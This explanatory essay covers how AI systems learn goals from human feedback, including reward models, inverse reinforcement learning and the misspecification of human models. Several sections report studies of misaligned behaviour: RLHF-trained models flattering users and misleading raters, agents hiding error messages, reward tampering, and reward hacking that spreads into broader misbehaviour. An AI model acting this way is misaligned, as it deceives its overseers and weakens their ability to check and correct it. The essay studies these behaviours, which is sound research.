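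OpenAI wrote afterwards that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which comes close to treating ratings as evidence. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it planned to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with honesty or personality block a release even if users liked the model. OpenAI made these commitments within days, before anyone could know how well they would work.

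### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

People's preference for agreement may be weaker than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

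Optimization can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Standard RLHF multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose raters pick an agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.1. If the original model agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model will agree 73% of the time. If β is 0.02, it will agree more than 99% of the time.

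*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how raters' comparisons produce a biased reward model and how training on that reward amplifies the bias in the model's behavior. It proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with users' opinions but otherwise changes the ordinary result as little as possible. The correction treats raters' slight preference for agreement as a known flaw in their feedback rather than something they want more of.

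Sycophancy remains common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. That figure doesn't show how much of the behavior comes from human feedback, since models may also learn to agree from the text they are trained on before RLHF.

### Do raters become easier to mislead?

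A system might also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

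RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the work. The raters also made more mistakes:

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Incorrect work that raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

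After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the training program cut the passages so short that more than 85% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound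 convincing.

The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both the language model and the reward model the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they brought back the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward hacking didn't return. They found milder problems of the same kind in the programming model but didn't retrain it, and they didn't repeat the human ratings.

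Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many training systems shorten texts and that busy raters can't check long documents. This reply has some merit, because people often judge work without reading everything behind it. However, the 2024 paper presented its training as standard and did not mention these restrictions. Its human ratings show that people found those particular models harder to judge, but they are weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has enough information to tell right from wrong.

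### Controlling the signal

A flattering chatbot still leaves the rating to the user. A more capable system might interfere with the rating process itself, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call *reward tampering*. In their running example, a robot pushes objects around a grid and gets a reward equal to

(diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

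A robot rewarded for diamonds in a goal area could push diamonds into the area, as the designer intended. It could also change the program that computes the reward so that rocks count as diamonds, or feed that program false information about what is in the area. If people train the reward function while the robot works, it could also influence their feedback or prevent them from correcting it.

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has a reason to do any of these things if it can do it and doing it would increase the reward the agent observes. Suppose the dog's trainer sends each +1 with a remote control and the dog finds the remote. With γ at 0.9, walking home has a return of 2.71, while pressing the button forever has a return of 10. The closest real case comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centers of their own brains and did so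 so persistently that they forgot to eat.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that if people send a reward whenever they like the state of the world, an agent could conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation could prove it wrong. A dog faces the same ambiguity if its trainer uses a remote to give it +1 for being home. "Being home earns +1" and "the remote earns +1" predict the same rewards as long as only the trainer uses the remote. The dog can test the difference by pressing the button itself, but it will then receive +1, which supports the second hypothesis.

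One solution from Everitt and colleagues is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. Suppose a robot rewarded for collecting diamonds considers changing its reward function to count rocks as diamonds. The change would bring in no diamonds by the current count, so the robot has no reason to make it. Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies and raise concerns about each. These include short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people, and agents that infer what people want from their behavior, as they should under the evidence reading.

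### Evidence the learner produced itself

A dog that treats praise as evidence gains nothing by pressing the button on the remote itself. The +1 would arrive whether the owner wants the dog in the house or only on the path. Since the signal has probability 1 under both goals, Bayes' rule does not change the dog's belief. As in an assistance game, the +1 also has no value to the dog in itself.

This protection disappears if the learner's own actions can determine what it will count as the goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the goal is to become a banker, the child can expect a reward of 10. If it is to become a doctor, the child can expect 1. The child may ask either parent, and what asking amounts to depends on how the parents would answer:

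| The parents' answers | What asking does | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals a fact that the child can't change | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Gives the same odds with either parent, though the two may answer differently | Unriggable but influenceable |
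| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Lets the child choose the goal | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother because bankers get more reward. Suppose asking her lowers the reward by 2 whatever the goal turns out to be. Someone who wants to be a banker then gets 8 instead of 10, and someone who wants to be a doctor gets −1 instead of 1, so asking her is worse for both goals. The child still asks her, because the child compares 8 as a banker with 1 as a doctor.

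A learner may be able to manipulate a process even if it can't push that process toward a particular goal. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal, a win for White or a win for Black, still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

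Armstrong and colleagues recommend that the goal depend only on facts outside the learner's control. Bayesian inference about a fixed goal meets this condition, but a rule such as "the goal is whatever the person finally approves" may not, because the learner can change what that is. So a designer who describes feedback as evidence must also make the program treat the goal as something that exists before the feedback and that its actions can't alter.

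### Raters who see only part of what happened

The dog gains nothing from pressing the remote because it knows where the +1 came from, but the cause of feedback is often harder to trace. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, studies people who judge a system from incomplete observations. In one example, an agent installs software while a person sees only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation worked or that it failed and the command hid the errors.

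Suppose the person values a working installation at +5 and a failed one at −5. If they see an empty log and think there is a 10% chance that it conceals an error, they expect a value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. Hiding the error in a failed installation therefore raises the feedback from −5 to 4, so a learner that maximizes this feedback learns to hide its errors. The incentive shrinks as the person becomes more suspicious, but it disappears only if they assume that every empty log hides a failure, in which case they would also give −5 to working installations that produced no messages.

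A learner that treats feedback as evidence can make a different mistake by misjudging what the person knew. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want working software or only a quiet log. An installation fails, the agent hides the error, and the person approves. If the learner believes the person knew about the failure, it might assume a 12% chance of approval from someone who wants working software and an 88% chance from someone who only wants a quiet log. The probability that the person only wants a quiet log then rises from 50% to 88%. If the learner knows the person saw only an empty log, approval is about equally likely under both goals, and it learns almost nothing about which one the person has.

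The learner used Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but it had the right model of how the approval arose only in the second. Lang and colleagues also found that even a learner that correctly models what people see can't always recover their goal, because different goals may lead to the same feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the researchers' summary of the work, describes a related case in which a model gives a user the answer they wanted and secretly changes a file to make it appear true. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly exploited users' inability to see that the booking had failed.

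### Does a trained system pursue reward?

The tampering argument assumes that a system trained with reward will come to pursue reward. Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent that learned to fetch pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred getting the reward without pizza to eating pizza without the reward.

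In many training algorithms, reward only sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the system has just done. The trained system may contain nothing that represents reward, so reward can shape its behavior without being what the system aims for. For example, the dog that follows a fixed table will walk past the remote if training never reinforced pressing it.

Turner's reply weakens the tampering argument but not the evidence of flattery or overoptimization. Training can reinforce flattery whenever it earns approval, even if the system has no concept of approval. The harmful tactics of Williams and colleagues' chatbots arose through random variation in their replies. When the researchers had one of these chatbots write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Turner would expect this, though a model's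 written reasoning may not show what produced its reply.

The reply also has limits. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay was about methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without planning from a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER, which planned its actions to get the most predicted reward, is a clear example. And if a system stumbles on a way to tamper during training, any algorithm that reinforces rewarded behavior will reinforce the tampering too.

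*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, found that models that learned to cheat for reward on programming tasks also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. When the training instructions permitted this kind of cheating, the models still learned to cheat, but the bad behavior largely failed to spread. People similarly distinguish bluffing at cards, where the rules allow it, from lying to a friend.

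The theory that reward simply becomes the system's aim doesn't readily explain this result, because the model was rewarded for cheating under both sets of instructions. The result fits Turner's claim that reward shapes a system, if we add that the context of a reward affects what the system learns from it. It also resembles the evidence reading, in which the same signal can support different conclusions depending on why the person gave it. But the training algorithm didn't reason about the designers' intentions, and the study doesn't show that the model did. The instructions may just have changed which of the model's existing habits the reward strengthened.

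The change may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for this kind of spread can leave a model that still behaves badly when certain cues appear in the context. If a model behaves badly only after instructions like those it saw in training, tests with everyday prompts will miss the problem, so researchers would also have to use prompts that resemble the training instructions.

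## Whether a goal can be inferred with a wrong model of the human

A learner that misjudges what a person could see may apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Any mistake in the human model can have the same effect, because the learner can infer a goal from the person's signals only through that model. Every available model is wrong in some way. The Boltzmann formula, for example, allows for random mistakes that become rarer as they become more serious, but people also misjudge odds, follow habits and choose small pleasures now over larger ones later.

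*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner can't work out both people's goals and their errors from their behavior alone.

### One trainer, three descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. The reward function R says what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns it into a policy π, so that

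p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and has to recover p and the reward function R. The theorem is that for every π and R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Suppose a trainer praises every step the dog takes toward the house and scolds every step away from it. Here are three descriptions of this trainer:

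| Description | What the trainer wants | How the trainer picks signals | What a machine that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | The dog indoors | Always gives the signal that serves the goal | Bring the dog in |
| Anti-rational | The dog outdoors | Always gives the signal that defeats the goal | Keep the dog out |
| Goalless | Nothing | Praises and scolds by reflex | Anything, since no outcome is better |

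All three descriptions predict the same signals, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. If a learner initially assigns the rational description 99 times the probability of the anti-rational one, that ratio will be the same after a million signals.

A milder problem, which economists also face, is that a reward equal to each action's log probability, log π(a | s), fits any behavior perfectly, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. But if researchers know how a person plans, they can recover the person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person in two sufficiently different environments. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an anti-rational trainer with the opposite goal acts the same as the rational one in every environment.

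The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner follows, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake the learner could have made.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.

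The goalless description comes close to this minimum because it needs only the policy, the instruction "do this whatever the reward", and a reward of 0. An empty version of the rational description, nearly as short, gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does at each moment and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns any description into its anti-rational opposite.

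A realistic description needs more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference and many others, so a learner built to favor short descriptions would reject it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty descriptions are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They argued, but didn't prove, that realistic descriptions are longer. Even if they are wrong, simplicity still can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

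### Ruling out the absurd descriptions

Nobody watching the trainer would believe the anti-rational description. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One modest assumption, already included in the Boltzmann formula, is that people choose what is better for their goals more often than what is worse. This rules out both the anti-rational trainer and the goalless one.

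This assumption has trouble with harder cases, such as someone who smokes every day but says they want to stop. It favors the conclusion that they want to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a richer assumption called *resource rationality*, that people make good use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, we can expect particular errors, such as falling back on habit when there is no time to plan, and choices made after long thought count for more. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered a related idea, that biases made sense in the conditions in which people evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply and objected that it confuses people's goals with evolution's.

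A learner can also ask the person what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same record of a person's behavior but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. A reliable statement from the person can show which world is the actual one. But calling the statement reliable assumes something about the person, because speaking is also behavior. The anti-rational trainer would say "I want the dog indoors" and mean the opposite. Still, the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than a full theory of how they plan.

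Experiments can help once the learner has ruled out the absurd planners. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that a user with a biased view of their results can act exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled payoffs. For instance, someone who counts every success double acts like someone whose successes are worth twice as much. The learner can't tell the two apart by watching, so the paper uses active intervention.

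Sometimes the learner doesn't need to know why the human wants something. Whether a dog's owner wants it indoors because of the cold or because of the traffic, the dog should go in. An error in the model of the human does no harm if it leaves the best action unchanged, which raises the question of which errors do that.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the standard human models. Let R\* be the person's true reward function and g the true process that turns a reward function into behavior. The learner assumes a different process f and, with unlimited data, settles on a reward function R̂ that fits:

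f(R̂) = g(R\*)

The question is whether R̂ and R\* have the same optimal policies. If f is the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate proved that this is guaranteed exactly when the policy π that g produces always satisfies, in every state s,

π(a | s) > 0 for every action a, and argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a)

The person must take every action at least occasionally and take the best action most often. If several actions tie for best, the person must take them equally often, but the person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

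Suppose someone has three routes to work and likes the river path best. They take it 40% of the time, the main road 35% and the back street 25%. A Boltzmann learner with β set to 1 will infer that the river path's reward is 0.13 higher than the main road's and 0.47 higher than the back street's. Those differences may be far from the truth, but the learner has identified the person's favorite route. If the person instead takes the main road 60% of the time out of habit, the learner will wrongly conclude that they like the main road best.

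A wrong value of β is even safer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β only rescales the reward. A person who is twice as reliable as the learner assumes looks like one who cares twice as much about everything, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the full ranking. If the model instead assumes that people always act optimally, no error in it is guaranteed to preserve that ranking.

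Mistakes about the discount factor γ, or about what actions lead to, are unsafe because potential-based rewards cancel out only at the right γ. Suppose the learner assumes that γ is 0.9, and an extra reward gives the dog 10 for each step outdoors and 100 for the step into the house. At 0.9, this adds 100 to the return whether the dog goes in or stays out forever, so the learner can't infer from any behavior whether to include it. If γ is actually 0.99, staying out forever adds 1,000, while going in at once from tile 3 adds only 100. A learner that happened to include the extra reward would then have a goal that keeps the dog outside.

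### How large the damage can be

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a slightly wrong γ can greatly distort the inferred reward. They had expected only slight damage in their 2022 paper, which counted two reward functions as either equivalent or not. The 2024 paper measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. However small the error in γ, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same holds for errors about what actions lead to. For any continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can move the inferred reward almost all the way to its opposite.

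If someone takes the river path 50.1% of the time and the main road 49.9%, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the conclusion about which route they prefer. That mistake does little harm if the person hardly cares which route they take, but it may do a lot of harm if they care and choose very unreliably.

These are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, maliciously chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better models would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions usually fails, because it requires a single reward function to fit the data best. They add that nobody has shown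 whether another assumption, a technical condition called strong log-concavity, normally holds.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that if a person acts as though pursuing a reward close to their true one, a machine using the learned reward will do about as well in a new environment as the person would. That is enough if the machine only has to match the person, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid the person's mistakes.

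Designers can reduce the risk by limiting which reward functions the learner considers. A learner that considers only a reward for being indoors could not add the extra reward for staying outside. Skalse and Abate mention this remedy but note that the true reward must be among those the designer allowed.

### Guessing how reliable people are

The theorem that a wrong β is harmless assumes unlimited data. Real learners often have only a few signals, and β then determines how far each one moves their beliefs. Suppose the dog considers it equally likely that its owner wants it in the house or in the garden. The owner compares two clips, and the first has a reward 1 higher than the second if the goal is the house, and 1 lower if the goal is the garden. The owner wants the dog in the house but picks the second clip by mistake. The dog's probability for the house falls to 0.38 if it assumes a β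 of 0.5, but to 0.007 if it assumes a β of 5, which leaves it almost certain of the wrong goal.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 10 × 10 grids of colored squares. The learner inferred how much a simulated person liked each color from five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops. One version of the learner assumed a β of 1, as many systems do. Another used a β estimated beforehand from 20 signals that the same simulated person gave while pursuing rewards the researchers already knew.

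When the simulated people made many mistakes, the version with the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as one that knew the true value. Overestimating β did serious damage, but underestimating it did little. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to guess low if they can't measure β.

Fitting β also helped with some errors that aren't random. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random:

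| Learner's human model | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β fixed at 1 | 0.37 |
| Boltzmann, β fitted | 0.11 |
| Exact model of both biases | 0.05 |

Fitting β didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so an estimate made with one goal was unreliable for the next. At extreme levels of optimism, every goal explained the behavior about equally badly.

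An accurate β matters more when the learner combines several kinds of feedback. If people give careful comparisons and clumsy demonstrations, using a single β for both gives the demonstrations too much influence, rather than just harmlessly rescaling the reward. A single β can also lead the learner to ask for the less informative kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found demonstrations most informative from reliable people but comparisons more informative from unreliable ones, because a careless demonstrator has many uninformative paths to choose from, while a comparison can offer just two informative ones. Asking for demonstrations first, which worked best in Jeon and colleagues' simulations, is therefore not always best.

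In a study with seven people, the controls sometimes slipped, which made demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. However, the researchers had assigned the participants their goals. Measuring β is harder when people pursue their own goals, because nobody knows the right answers.

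### Better predictions and worse inferences

A more detailed model of the human isn't always safer. Milli and Dragan found that a robot assuming people act literally was more robust than one assuming they are teaching.

Milli and Dragan found that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of people who had a reason to teach. The literal model fitted the rest better. When they simulated this mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop accounts for only part of the gap with real people, so real people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified.

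Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts behavior better can be worse for inferring goals. In their example, people with goal 1 give signal A twice and signal B once, and people with goal 2 give B twice and C four times. An accurate model assigns B a probability of one-third under either goal, so the learner can't infer the goal from B. A less accurate model assigns B a probability of two-thirds under goal 2. With this model, the learner predicts the signals less well but guesses goal 2 after a B, which is right in two cases out of three.

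The example depends on the learner wrongly assuming that the two goals are equally common, when goal 2 accounts for six of the nine signals. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model is also better at inferring goals. The example shows that correcting one of a learner's assumptions can make its inferences about goals worse if another assumption is still wrong. Designers therefore have a reason to test human models on how well they recover goals as well as how well they predict behavior.

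All the models so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even work on uncertain or error-prone people usually makes this assumption, although people may still be learning what to do while the machine watches them.

### Many raters, one reward model

Designers of language models usually fit one reward model to comparisons made by many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

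In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of value from hearing about it, while the other 20% gain 10. The average effect of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favor not mentioning it, so the reward model learns that the chatbot shouldn't.

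Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard fitting procedure ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

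Someone who reads feedback as evidence can answer that the human model was wrong to treat the crowd as one noisy person. The remedy is to include the differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. They trained it on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling it which was which. Then they tested it on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

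| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

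Judging replies by the low end of the range penalizes any reply that some raters would strongly dislike, which helps against jailbreaks but wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students. If leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone and mentioning it is worth −1 at worst, a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. A better human model can reveal that raters disagree, but the designer still has to decide whose interests should prevail and find out how much is at stake for each group.

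### Whether there is a goal to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have a fixed goal for a machine to infer. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. A preference only ranks one option above another without explaining why, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone deciding whether to stay poor in a democracy or move to a rich country without political freedom may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal, which no single reward function can represent.

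One proposal is that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A good assistant wouldn't help a user do something just because the user currently wants it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences could therefore succeed by changing what people want. This threatens the condition that keeps an evidence-based learner from manipulating its own feedback, which is that the goal must exist before the feedback and lie outside the learner's control.

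The evidence reading can accommodate part of this criticism. The learner could infer something other than a reward function, such as a set of values, a goal that changes over time, or a standard for a role, and it could conclude that someone has no preference between two options. Its model of the human could be Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own account of choice, in which people evaluate options by several values, weigh these against each other where they can, and then decide. A system that follows agreed standards would also have to use what people say and do as evidence of what they mean by words like "helpful".

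But a learner can't infer which of a person's changing preferences should count, or whether it may influence them. Those are choices about what the machine should serve, and the designer has to make them before the learner can treat anything as evidence. Standards agreed in advance have an advantage here, because a single conversation can't change them.

### The assumptions in the other readings

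A designer can't avoid these problems by choosing another reading. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that any reward-learning method "embeds a model of the human data generator". Treating praise as a reward assumes that the trainer has set incentives that work for a maximizer, and the dog that shuttles between tiles shows what happens when that assumption is false. TAMER's assumption that labels stay fixed led it to treat weaker praise as a correction, and Advise's assumption that errors are random makes it keep favoring steps the trainer has stopped approving of. Advise at least includes an explicit estimate of how often the trainer is right. Reward maximizers and TAMER assign no probabilities to praise or criticism, so their assumptions about people are easier to overlook and harder to test.

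A mistake can do more harm when a machine treats feedback as evidence about what the human wants than when it treats feedback as a reward. A dog that learns from a wrong label will take a wrong step in situations like those its trainer rated, but a dog that infers the wrong goal may pursue it in places where nobody has given it any feedback. A wrong model of the human can also make a machine dismiss attempts to correct it.

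### Testing human models

No amount of data can rule out an anti-rational trainer, so that part of the dispute depends on assumptions about people. Researchers can, however, test how much harm ordinary errors in a human model do. They could pay people according to a known scoring rule, as in the delivery-van studies, and collect praise, comparisons and demonstrations. They could then give these signals to learners with different human models and to learners that use the other readings. All the learners would be tested in new layouts where copying the person would fail. If the reward lost grows roughly in proportion to the error in the human model, Hong and colleagues' optimism is justified. If some models that predict people well still lead to large losses, Skalse and Abate's worst cases also occur in practice.

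Such a test assigns people their goals, so it can't show whether they have stable goals of their own. To test that, researchers would have to infer what someone wants from each of three sources separately: their choices, their explanations, and their judgment after seeing the results. They would then repeat the process weeks later with different wording. If the answers largely agree, there is something stable for a learner to infer. If they depend mostly on the wording or the latest conversation, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case for agreed standards becomes much stronger.
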